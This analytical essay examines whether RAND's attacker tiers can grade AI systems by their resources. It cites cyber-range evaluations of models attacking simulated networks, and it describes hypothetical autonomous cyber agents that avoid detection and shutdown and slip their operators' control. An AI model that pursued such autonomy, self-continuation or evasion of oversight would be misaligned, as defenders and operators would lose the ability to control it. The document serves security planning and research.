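# Grading AI systems by resources, using the tiers that security practice applies to human attackers

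## How security practice grades human attackers

An attacker tier is one step on an ordered scale that security planners use to sort the people and groups who might attack a computer system. The scale usually runs from an amateur working alone with a little money to a national intelligence service. Planners place an attacker by the people, money, time, skill, and existing tools it can bring to an operation, and by any access it already has to the target. Security specialists call the source of a possible attack a threat actor, a term that normally means a person or group but can also cover an AI system.

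In AI, the best-known scale of this kind comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report covers how AI companies can prevent the theft of weights, the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Sella Nevo and his five co-authors had human thieves in mind, such as hackers, criminal gangs, spies and disloyal staff. Operators now also let AI systems work on computers with their own tools and accounts, so these systems are also possible sources of attack. Whether the same scale can grade them depends on what it measures and how much it relies on facts about people.

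### What a tier is for

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it. An ordinary office lock keeps out a passer-by but won't stop a professional burglar for long. Once a planner has named the attacker that a defence must withstand, she can list what the defence needs, and someone else can test whether it meets those requirements.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built a planning method called Cyber Prep on this idea. An organisation first judges the level of the adversary it faces, then uses that to set the level of preparedness it aims for. Level 5, "advanced", covers a nation-state's military, possibly backed by its intelligence service, or a very sophisticated insurgent or terrorist group. MITRE also lists typical goals for each level. A level 5 adversary typically wants to severely undermine or destroy an organisation's ability to do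 its work. RAND's categories leave out goals because its report considers only one, the theft of weights.

RAND notes that general frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have moved away from predefined levels and let each organisation set its own requirements. That suits a firm that mostly risks its own money. But without a common way to calibrate threats, organisations can reach very different ideas of what robust security takes, which RAND considers a problem where a theft would hurt people outside the firm. By 2024, several AI companies had published voluntary policies that promised protection in proportion to a model's dangers. These policies often named the threat actors a model should be safe from, but they did not yet contain concrete security plans. The RAND scale was meant to give companies and policymakers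 a common yardstick.

### The five operational capacity categories

RAND calls its tiers operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, and orders them by the resources and capabilities behind an offensive cyber operation. The table gives shortened definitions.

| Category | People | Budget for the operation | Time | Expertise | Infrastructure and access at the outset | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
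| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 | Up to $1,000 | Several days | Some limited professional expertise in information security | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | Broadly capable in information security | Personal cyber infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
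| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Up to $1 million | Several months | Experienced information security professionals | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target (insiders have far fewer resources and significant access) | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Up to $10 million | A year | Experience across cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
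| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Years | Years ahead of the public state of the art in several professions | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades; the same state resources | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

Later writers quote RAND's five dollar figures accurately but often omit that each is a ceiling on spending for one specific operation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models nine scenarios of AI-assisted cybercrime, keeps RAND's wording for an OC1 fraudster, with several days and up to $1,000. Its OC2 attackers are about one to three people "with resources of around $10,000", where RAND has a single individual. One of its OC3 gangs keeps the original ceiling of $1 million, while another has about ten people and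 resources of around $1 million. "Around" turns a ceiling into a typical value, and "resources" reads like what the group owns, where RAND meant what it spends on one operation. A gang that has $1 million may well spend $10,000 on a given target.

RAND grades operations rather than organisations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one tier. A capable hacker group falls in OC2 when it runs an untargeted or low-priority attack, but might reach OC3 when it concentrates on one victim. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only the handful that matter most to them are run at OC5. Assigning an attacker to a tier therefore requires guessing how much of its resources it will commit.

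RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, so a group of thirty people with $3 million to spend would sit between OC3 and OC4. Readers are meant to pick the category closest to the operation they worry about and adjust for the differences. The titles are only intuitive examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two differ. The steps between categories are also uneven. Money rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, which is a millionfold overall. Headcount rises only a thousandfold and is the same in OC1 and OC2. Besides having more money, an OC2 attacker is a better hacker than an OC1 attacker and has some tools of his own and a few more weeks.

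At OC4, the maximum budget divided by headcount is $100,000 per person for a year of specialist work, which leaves little for anything besides pay. This implies that the budget doesn't cover infrastructure, and RAND's discussion of costs supports that reading. An analyst might estimate that a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that has already built such tools and maintains them pays much less to use one again. Two attackers with the same budget can therefore have very different capabilities, and in the upper tiers much depends on what they already have at the start.

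The RAND report acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure, but chooses to "simplify these factors into a single scale". By definition, each category includes the capacities of every category below it. This seems a fair simplification for outside attackers, since a group that can hire a hundred specialists can normally also afford servers. It fits insiders badly, and RAND put them in OC3 because defending against them takes an investment comparable to defending against other attackers in that category.

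### How RAND made the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts: six national security officials who specialise in information security, six people from the security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND drew up the five categories in consultation with experts. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways an attacker could get closer to the weights, and kept a vector only if it found real cases of its use or if experts vouched for it.

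The experts then estimated how feasible each attack vector was for each category of attacker, and RAND showed them tentative scores and collected corrections. Workshops followed, where the experts could argue with one another directly. Most commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, so not commenting on a score in effect counted as rough agreement. Some also gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not mathematical averages. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. It overrode the experts only where evidence directly contradicted a claim, for example when someone thought a type of attacker was incapable of something that such attackers had already done.

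The scores are therefore organised judgement, and views converged much more on OC1 to OC3 than on OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders who reason from public cases will rate states too low. RAND's spending thresholds are also judgements. They came out of consultation and are round numbers, so the difference between an operation that costs $900,000 and one that costs $1.1 million means little. By contrast, the more recent *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) derived its tiers from clusters in data on what threat actors had actually spent, then checked them against market prices for computing power, cyber tools and laboratory equipment.

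### From a tier of attacker to a level of defence

RAND scores every attack vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent. For example, bribing an insider or otherwise winning their cooperation scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 across the five categories. A lone hacker with $10,000 will probably fail at this, while a crime syndicate will probably succeed, and the chance doesn't rise much between the syndicate and a major intelligence agency.

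Each of those scores rests on several assumptions. The victim is an average technology company with only ubiquitous security measures. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the thief get the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them by itself. Where a category contains many sorts of attacker, as OC3 does, the score is for whichever of them is best at the attack in question. RAND asked for the probability that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks, so the score already accounts for a criminal's fear of prison.

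A score also describes only one attempt, and RAND warns that when many operations of the same category are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score suggests. If ten independent attempts each had a 20 per cent chance of success, the top of the band for the lowest score, the chance of at least one success would be about 89 per cent.

RAND places a measure that protects against a given vector in the lowest level of defence whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so protections against it start at the third level, where RAND introduces a programme against insider threats. At the second level, RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model and warns that they are one of the biggest remaining risks. RAND counts eight vectors that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, but its published table shows nine,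 including armed break-ins and the planting of job candidates. A company that expects only criminals does not need to defend against these. RAND later adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts to account for interactions between measures and the need for several layers of protection in case one fails.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1), an SL2 system can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2), and each higher level is matched to the next attacker category. The definition of SL5 is more tentative, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations. RAND lists benchmark measures for each level, including two independent layers of security for SL3, four for SL4 and eight for SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody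 could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

A company can use these levels to make a promise that outsiders understand, since SL3 means protection against syndicates and insiders. How well anyone can check the promise is disputable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the safety policies that AI companies publish, points out that the RAND levels define the attacker in numbers but give no number for how "likely" a system must be to stop the attack. A system that stops 70 per cent of OC2 operations and one that stops 99 per cent could both claim SL2. The assessment also objects to one company's promise of security only "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", which is looser still.

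### The same categories for a different asset

RAND has since applied the categories beyond model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. Such an insight may fit in a few lines of code or a few sentences of conversation, and it is held in documents, chat messages and people's heads as well as on servers. The report reproduces the five operational capacity definitions word for word and adds five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each a set of defences meant to stop attackers in the operational capacity category of the same number.

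The method followed the earlier one on a smaller scale. Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025, ten in person and ten asynchronously, and follow-up interviews resolved unclear points. The experts rated whether each attack vector was feasible for each category of attacker and how well defenders could mitigate it. Comparing the two ratings produced "gap scores", which showed where a draft security level was too weak or too strong. The final list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories as before. Six are new and specific to insights, including the risk from former employees and shoulder surfing (reading a screen over someone's shoulder).

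The categories needed no rewriting for the second report, which is modest evidence that they apply in other settings. Nevo is an author of both reports, both concern people stealing from AI companies, and only what they steal has changed. The tiers also separated attackers less well the second time. Participants rated human intelligence threats, and weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including OC1. For example, somebody who overhears a researcher on a train needs no budget. An attacker's resources predict what it can do only where the target makes resources necessary, and for some targets the lowest tier has enough.

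The 2026 paper also considers what happens after a theft. Stolen weights work immediately, but a stolen training recipe is worth little to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Such a thief could still sell it to someone better equipped. The operational capacity categories grade an attacker's means of breaking in, not the means of exploiting what was stolen.

### What other scales measure

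RAND's choice to put everything on one line looks less inevitable beside the alternatives, some of them much older.

Analysts often share information about cyberattacks in STIX, a common format maintained by the standards body OASIS; *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) is a recent edition. STIX has separate vocabularies for an attacker's resources and its sophistication, a separation OASIS had already made in an early draft of version 2.0. *Attack Resource Level*, a section of the 2.0 text, lists the resource levels as individual, club, contest, team, organization and government, and traces them to a library of threat types that Intel published in 2007. These levels are kinds of group, with no dollar amounts attached. Because skill has its own field, an analyst can record that an attacker has government backing but poor methods, or that it is a highly skilled person working alone. On RAND's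 scale, the analyst would have to leave out one of these two facts. RAND cites STIX for its qualitative treatment of some of these aspects.

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, Special Publication 800-30, comes from a more general tradition of risk management. It has a scale for an adversary's capability and treats intent and targeting as separate characteristics. It also splits the likelihood of an attack into the chance that an adversary starts one and the chance that harm follows if it does. RAND's feasibility scores combine much of this, because they include the attacker's willingness. Under NIST's approach, a planner can record that a highly capable adversary has no interest in her organisation without changing the adversary's capability rating. NIST also tells organisations to keep monitoring adversaries' capabilities, intentions and targets and to update the assessment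 when they change, so each rating applies as of a particular date.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products such as smartcards, takes a third approach and grades the attack itself. Evaluators following its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calculate an "attack potential" by adding up points for what the attack requires. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, summarises the ranges. Time runs from 1 point for under a week to 19 for more than six months, and expertise from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team with several kinds of expert. Knowledge of the product runs from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets, and window of opportunity from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access. Equipment also adds points, as in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with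 Security Boxes* (2025), in which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapts the method to one class of device.

Adding points lets one resource make up for another. With unlimited access and standard equipment, a layman who needs more than six months and only public information scores 19. Several experts who hold critical secrets and finish within a week score 20 (1 for time, 8 for expertise and 11 for knowledge). Common Criteria thus gives the two attacks nearly the same score, though RAND's table would put the attackers several rows apart. The smartcard version scores each attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card, because an attack may take many resources to find and few to repeat, like the Chrome exploit that a state has already paid for.

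### Where an AI system would enter the scale

Some columns in RAND's table need to be reinterpreted for an AI system, which has no payroll or salary, while others carry over directly. An affordance is a resource or opportunity to act that a system's environment gives it, such as a tool, an account, a budget or network access. For example, a company might set an AI system to maintain its website and give it a login to one server, a $200 monthly allowance for cloud services and an open internet connection. These affordances correspond fairly closely to RAND's budget and infrastructure columns, and to the access that separates an insider from an outsider. Expertise is different because it belongs to the system, and the operator cannot grant or revoke it as he can an account. Headcount and time are even harder to translate, because one system may run as many copies at once and may work much faster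 or more slowly than a person, depending on the task.

A deployment is one continuous period in which a system runs for a given operator and purpose. The system's starting position is the set of affordances it has when the deployment begins. The operator normally knows this position, having chosen it, and could record it before the system starts running. RAND's definitions similarly describe an operation by its budget, its duration and the infrastructure the attacker already holds. They also assume that the attacker's means stay roughly within the stated limits until the operation ends. The question is whether a planner can grade a system's starting position on a scale like OC1 to OC5 and rely on that grade to choose the defences.

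## The case for giving AI systems human-equivalent tiers

The simplest way to grade an AI system is by which human attackers it can match, regardless of what its operator gave it to start with. On this view, a system is an OC3 threat actor if it can carry out on its own an operation that would otherwise take a cybercrime syndicate. The argument is that a hospital that loses its patient records suffers the same harm whether an AI system or a syndicate took them, and its security staff have to prepare for the same break-in either way.

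Some writers on AI security assign the tier to a person who attacks with the help of AI, and ask whether the AI makes that person as effective as someone from a higher tier. Others assign it to the AI system, because the system runs the operation. Evidence about a person with an AI assistant covers only part of what a system could do alone, since the person supplies the money, accounts and machines.

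### Tiers for people who use AI

In 2024 the usual worry was that a chatbot would give expert help to an unskilled person. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) addresses that worry with a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer could use the template to argue that a model is unable to cause serious cyber harm, even with its safeguards removed.

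The template lists seven threat actors, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state. It defines uplift as AI assistance that lets an attacker perform like one from a higher tier. The developer begins with the easiest route to serious harm, because a model that doesn't help there probably won't help much with harder ones. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer picks test tasks that represent this work, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver retrieves a hidden string from a vulnerable system. The developer then uses experiments or expert estimates to establish how well a cybersecurity apprentice, with one to three years of professional experience, does on the same tasks without help. If the non-expert with the model still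 scores below the apprentice, the model gives no uplift in that scenario.

The four lowest actors in the template each have a budget of up to $1,000 and differ mainly in training, so uplift between those tiers means a gain in skill. The person supplies the money, so the argument doesn't require the model to have any. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to test the model with whatever computing budget, internet access and other aids such a person could realistically give it, so the human's tier also determines what the model can use. They left threats from AI acting autonomously to later research and called such abilities speculative at the time.

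*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, uses the tiers differently. In its nine scenarios the attacker is still a person or group, and using AI doesn't change the attacker's tier. An "OC3 actor" is one that would run operations at OC3 at most, and it remains an OC3 actor after it starts using AI. The AI instead changes four numbers: how many such actors attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Together these give an expected loss in dollars per year.

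Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lets the same attacker take on harder targets. One pair sets an OC3 ransomware gang against a small company and then a large one. The other sets an OC4 group against a small infrastructure facility and then a large one. The group tries to disrupt each facility by moving from the office network into the industrial controls. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, guided by AI scores on two public hacking benchmarks, and language models prompted to act as experts produced many more estimates. By these estimates, the best AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The research team found no consistent pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more, and advised readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. Since language models produced so many of the estimates, the seven-out-of-nine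 result deserves little weight by itself.

The four-number approach does capture an effect that the idea of promotion misses. Suppose AI lets an OC3 gang attack twice as many companies a year, with the same chance of success each time. The gang does twice the damage, but each operation is still OC3 because the scale rates single operations and doesn't count them.

### A tier for the system itself

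In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, which applies a RAND category to the AI system. The paper describes a kind of system that did not yet exist, abbreviated HACCA, that could plan and run a whole cyber campaign without human supervision. A HACCA would need operational capabilities to keep the campaign going, including setting up servers, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating many running copies, and avoiding detection and shutdown. It would also need offensive cyber capabilities, meaning that it could chain many steps together against a well-defended network, over weeks or even years, and keep its foothold on several machines.

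The minimum standard is OC3, which Ee and colleagues describe as an operation on the scale of ten experienced hackers working for several months and spending up to $1 million. They give two reasons for this threshold. First, operations at this scale are no longer opportunistic but sustained campaigns that can badly damage well-defended targets. They cite the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. Second, OC3 operations can achieve state goals such as high-priority espionage, attacks on critical infrastructure, or access planted before a conflict. States would therefore want to build AI systems capable of these operations, and would also have to defend against them.

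Both reasons concern what OC3 operations do to their targets, and neither depends on anything specific to AI. That is reasonable for a threshold of concern, and it also makes the threshold easy for others to adopt. But an article based on the paper, Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, has already changed the wording. It sets the minimum at roughly tens of hackers with a budget of at least a million dollars. This turns RAND's upper limit into a minimum, so a system that barely meets the article's threshold already exceeds the OC3 headcount.

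Ee and colleagues treat a HACCA as a weapon while people control it, and its operator as the threat actor. They consider three ways operators could lose control. The system might pursue goals its operator didn't intend, an adversary might hijack it, or several agents might interact in ways that none of their operators foresaw. An uncontrolled HACCA would count as a new threat actor. Ee and colleagues think early HACCAs would be unlikely to become threat actors, because they would have to keep themselves running and stick to their own objectives while various parties tried to shut them down.

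The best reason to assign a tier to an AI system itself is that people could lose control of it. A ransomware gang's AI can share the gang's tier, because the gang chooses the targets and pays for the servers. But if nobody can direct the system, no person's tier describes the threat, so a defender who wants to use the scale has to grade the system.

Ee and colleagues use OC3 as a single threshold and do not propose sorting every AI system into a tier from OC1 to OC5. The broader position that any system belongs in the tier whose operations it can match extends their idea. Applying it requires a way to tell which operations a given system can match.

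### How soon a system might reach OC3

One widely used measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks it for software engineering, and AISI has done so for cyber tasks. Ee and colleagues assumed that a HACCA needs a horizon of one month, which they count as about 192 working hours, and projected two trends forward to that point.

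For operational capabilities, the paper uses METR's software figures. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and the paper assumes that horizons double about every seven months. Reaching 192 hours would take about 4.9 doublings, until the last quarter of 2028. For offensive capabilities, the paper uses AISI's figure of 1 hour 20 minutes, probably from mid-2025, and a doubling time of about eight months. Reaching 192 hours would then take 7.2 doublings, until the second quarter of 2030. The paper calls the result a rough sketch. If the requirement were six months instead of one, the window would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

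The trend has been faster since. In May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI said that METR's data showed a doubling roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that its own cyber estimates were consistent with this. At that rate, the same calculation has the software line reaching one month in the late summer of 2027 and the cyber line at about the end of that year. AISI also warned against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure. It had capped how many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt could use, and without the cap the models would have succeeded too often for it to calculate horizons reliably.

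Faster doubling doesn't settle whether one month is the right target. A month of one person's work is far less than the OC3 operation in the definition of a HACCA. Ten people working for three months at 160 hours a month put in 4,800 person-hours, which is 25 times the 192 hours in the projection. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or a little over a year and a half at the recent pace and about three years at the slower rates in the paper. This probably overstates the distance, because a team divides its work and no member has to keep track of all 4,800 hours of it. Each member works for three months, or 480 hours, which is only 1.3 doublings beyond the target.

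Reliability is a further complication. GPT-5.2's horizon falls from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Some steps in an attack allow only one try before the defenders notice, but others, such as developing an exploit on the attacker's own machine, can fail a hundred times and use only computing time. Ee and colleagues make both points and conclude that cheaper computing could make such systems dangerous even without better models.

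### Twenty hours against 4,800

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked, offer a more direct test than time horizons. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution by a model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10, while the next best model averaged 16. AISI found that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10. Both versions had the same name, so a tier assigned to "Claude Mythos Preview"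 in April would have needed rechecking by May.

An OC3 operation takes 4,800 person-hours, 240 times the 20 hours needed for the range. If "several" means three throughout RAND's table, an OC1 attacker works for about 24 hours and an OC2 attacker for about 120, so by labour alone the range falls in the lowest tier. By difficulty it belongs higher, because a hobbyist with limited expertise would be unlikely to complete its 32 chained steps in any number of days. Counting person-hours treats an amateur's hour and a specialist's hour as equal, which is one reason to be wary of converting tiers into hours.

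The comparison also leaves out parallel work. Ten hackers can pursue ten lines of attack at once, and a model can pursue far more if someone pays to run enough copies. But 240 separate 20-hour jobs don't add up to a campaign unless something keeps track of what each copy has learned and decides what to try next. Running a model repeatedly on the same short cyber range doesn't test whether it can do that.

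An OC3 group also spends part of its several months avoiding detection, and may wait weeks between steps. In The Last Ones, AISI did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. Industry averages collected by Ee and colleagues suggest that little of a campaign is fast technical work. Attackers typically move from the first machine to a second in about 48 minutes, try to take over the directory that controls a company's Windows accounts within about 11 hours of getting in, and steal data after about three days. Whole campaigns, from preparation to exit, last from months to years.

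The range was also weakly defended, with no active defenders or defensive tools. The model began with network access, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company networks once it was inside, but could not tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them, Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separately administered parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders planted no route to compromise, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra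 succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run.

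Zero Energy only partly answers the objection about defended targets, because no human or AI team was there to respond to alerts, and AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. The goal was also limited to obtaining one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to gain control). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI describing its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling".

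As of December 2026, the evidence puts two models well past an amateur, and perhaps level with experienced professionals, at the stage that follows entry to a network, but it does not put any model at OC3 for a whole operation. A defender who waited for proof of a full months-long campaign before using the label OC3 would apply it late, because no public cyber range lasts for months.

### What human-equivalent tiers get right

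Zero Energy also supplies an argument for grading by results that does not depend on any forecast. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took less than a day. By money and time that is an OC1 operation, since RAND's amateurs can spend up to $1,000 over several days, but nobody would plan for the attacker in that simulation as a hobbyist. RAND's budgets indicate danger because human expertise is expensive. At the OC3 ceiling, $1 million spread over 4,800 hours comes to $208 an hour, so the median run cost less than one hour of a syndicate's work. Once software supplies the expertise, the price of an operation is a poor guide to its quality, and a planner who ranks AI systems by spending will put some very capable ones at the bottom.

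The $168 covers only the model's computing. AISI supplied the attacking machine and the connection to the network, and it tested the models with cyber safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards or obtain an unrestricted model of similar ability, and then get into the network. Even if these steps multiplied the cost by five, the total would stay under RAND's ceiling for amateurs.

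Human-equivalent tiers also let defenders reuse RAND's attack scores and security levels. If a developer announced that its newest model could run operations like those of an OC3 group, a security manager elsewhere could look up which attacks become likely at OC3 and check her defences against them. A report that the model solves AISI's range in 6 of 10 attempts would help her much less. Officials can also use the tiers to compare threats from people and from AI on one list, which matters when the same defence budget has to cover both.

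The tiers partly reflect traits of human attackers. RAND's scores include an attacker's willingness to run risks such as arrest, and a syndicate relies partly on cash and personal contacts to bribe insiders. An AI system that matches ten hackers at technical attacks may be much worse than a syndicate at recruiting a disgruntled employee, or better if it can send convincing messages to thousands of people. "Matches OC3" is therefore a safe description only for the technical attack vectors on RAND's list, and someone would have to score the AI system separately on the others.

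### Two copies of one model

The more serious problem is that a human-equivalent tier measures what a system can accomplish but does not reflect what its operator gave it. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same model, which tests on a cyber range have put at OC3. One copy answers staff questions in a chat window and has no tools, internet connection or way to run code. The other manages the company's computing, so it has a command line, an open internet connection and a cloud account with $50,000 in it.

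Both copies have identical weights and would perform equally well on the same attacking machine, so both are graded OC3. But the chat copy cannot reach other computers. It can do harm only through a person who acts on its answers, so the risk depends on that person's tier and the uplift the copy provides. The cloud copy could rent servers and start scanning other networks within minutes. Its $50,000 is more than RAND allows an OC2 operation and far less than the ceiling for OC3. Grading the two deployments alike gives the company no reason to guard the cloud copy more closely, although it is plainly the more urgent worry.

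AISI ran into a milder version of this by accident. The models were supposed to attack Zero Energy from outside the protected part of the network, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach internal services directly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from a position of "assumed compromise", though still without any login credentials. It is unknown how much this helped, because AISI has no comparable runs from outside. It plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. If a model scored perfectly from inside but poorly from outside, it would match different human attackers depending on where it started.

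Token budgets have a similar effect. In The Last Ones, models completed more steps as AISI raised the token budget, up to its limit of 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. An operator who pays for 10 million tokens therefore gets a weaker attacker from the same model than one who pays for 100 million. A claim that a model "can match OC3 operations" is incomplete unless it specifies the access and the token budget.

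Someone who favours human-equivalent tiers can reply that we should grade the deployed system, with its tools and accounts, rather than the bare model. Then the chat copy drops to the bottom of the scale and the cloud copy stays high. This is a good reply, and it fits how Ee and colleagues define a HACCA, since a system without servers or money would lack much of what they mean by operational capability. They also point out that a HACCA could set up its own infrastructure only if it were already running on some computers with some access. But the reply makes the position less simple, because a planner must look at the system's starting position after all and then decide how far skill makes up for missing resources. RAND's experts made that judgement for human groups, whose skill and resources usually rise together. The operator of an AI system can set them independently, by giving a highly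 skilled model no resources or a mediocre one a large account.

A HACCA's ability may not match the resources of the groups that can run it. Ee and colleagues guess that the first suitable model would need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. If the model had around ten trillion weights, only OC4 or OC5 groups could afford to start a HACCA. If it were smaller or more efficient, OC3 groups could too. A system that performs at OC3 might therefore be available, for a while, only to attackers with ten or a hundred times as many people as an OC3 group. Calling it an OC3 threat would describe its attacks accurately but mislead readers about who is likely to launch them.

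How much this matters depends on who is using the grade. The hospital's security staff can't know which AI systems might attack them or what accounts those systems hold, so it is sensible for them to assume a capable, properly equipped model, and a human-equivalent tier describes that well enough. The company with the two copies knows what it gave each one and can change it quickly. A grade that stays at OC3 when the cloud account shrinks from $50,000 to $50 leaves out what the company can most easily control. A further problem is that the smaller account might not stay small once the system is running.

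## The case for rating each resource separately

An operator can set an AI system's skill and its resources independently, so a planner may prefer to replace the single tier with a resource profile, which rates money, time, infrastructure and each other kind of resource separately. A profile takes more work than a tier, and the extra work is worthwhile only if a planner can infer little about one resource from another.

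### Why one ladder works for people

The resources of human attackers tend to rise together for economic reasons. Skilled hackers expect pay, so a group needs money to hire many of them. An operation that lasts for months needs people who can afford to work on it for that long. Custom tools and private servers take staff to build, and groups that keep staff accumulate both over the years. An investigator who learns that a hundred specialists worked on one operation for a year can therefore guess a good deal about its budget and equipment, and a tier is shorthand for that guess.

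Investigators also reason in the other direction, from the attack to the attacker. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts that for decades they treated a sophisticated intrusion as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. That inference was useful as long as few people outside governments could assemble the necessary skill.

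These links mostly don't hold for an AI system. Its skill comes from training, which ends before the operator decides what to give it, and training a better model doesn't give it better accounts.

The resources are probably still somewhat correlated, because operators trust better models with longer tasks and bigger budgets, and because the largest models cost so much to run that only well-funded customers use them heavily. But this depends on operators' habits, which may differ even between two teams in one company.

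### Zhang's six attributes

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, contains a ready-made set of separate ratings. Zhang wanted AI developers to state exactly which attacker a misuse test imitates before they run it. He was mainly concerned with companies that publish their model weights, since they cannot take a release back. His taxonomy covers attackers who use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

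| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls its own copy | Builds workflows and tools around models | Changes the weights directly | Redefines what the field thinks possible |
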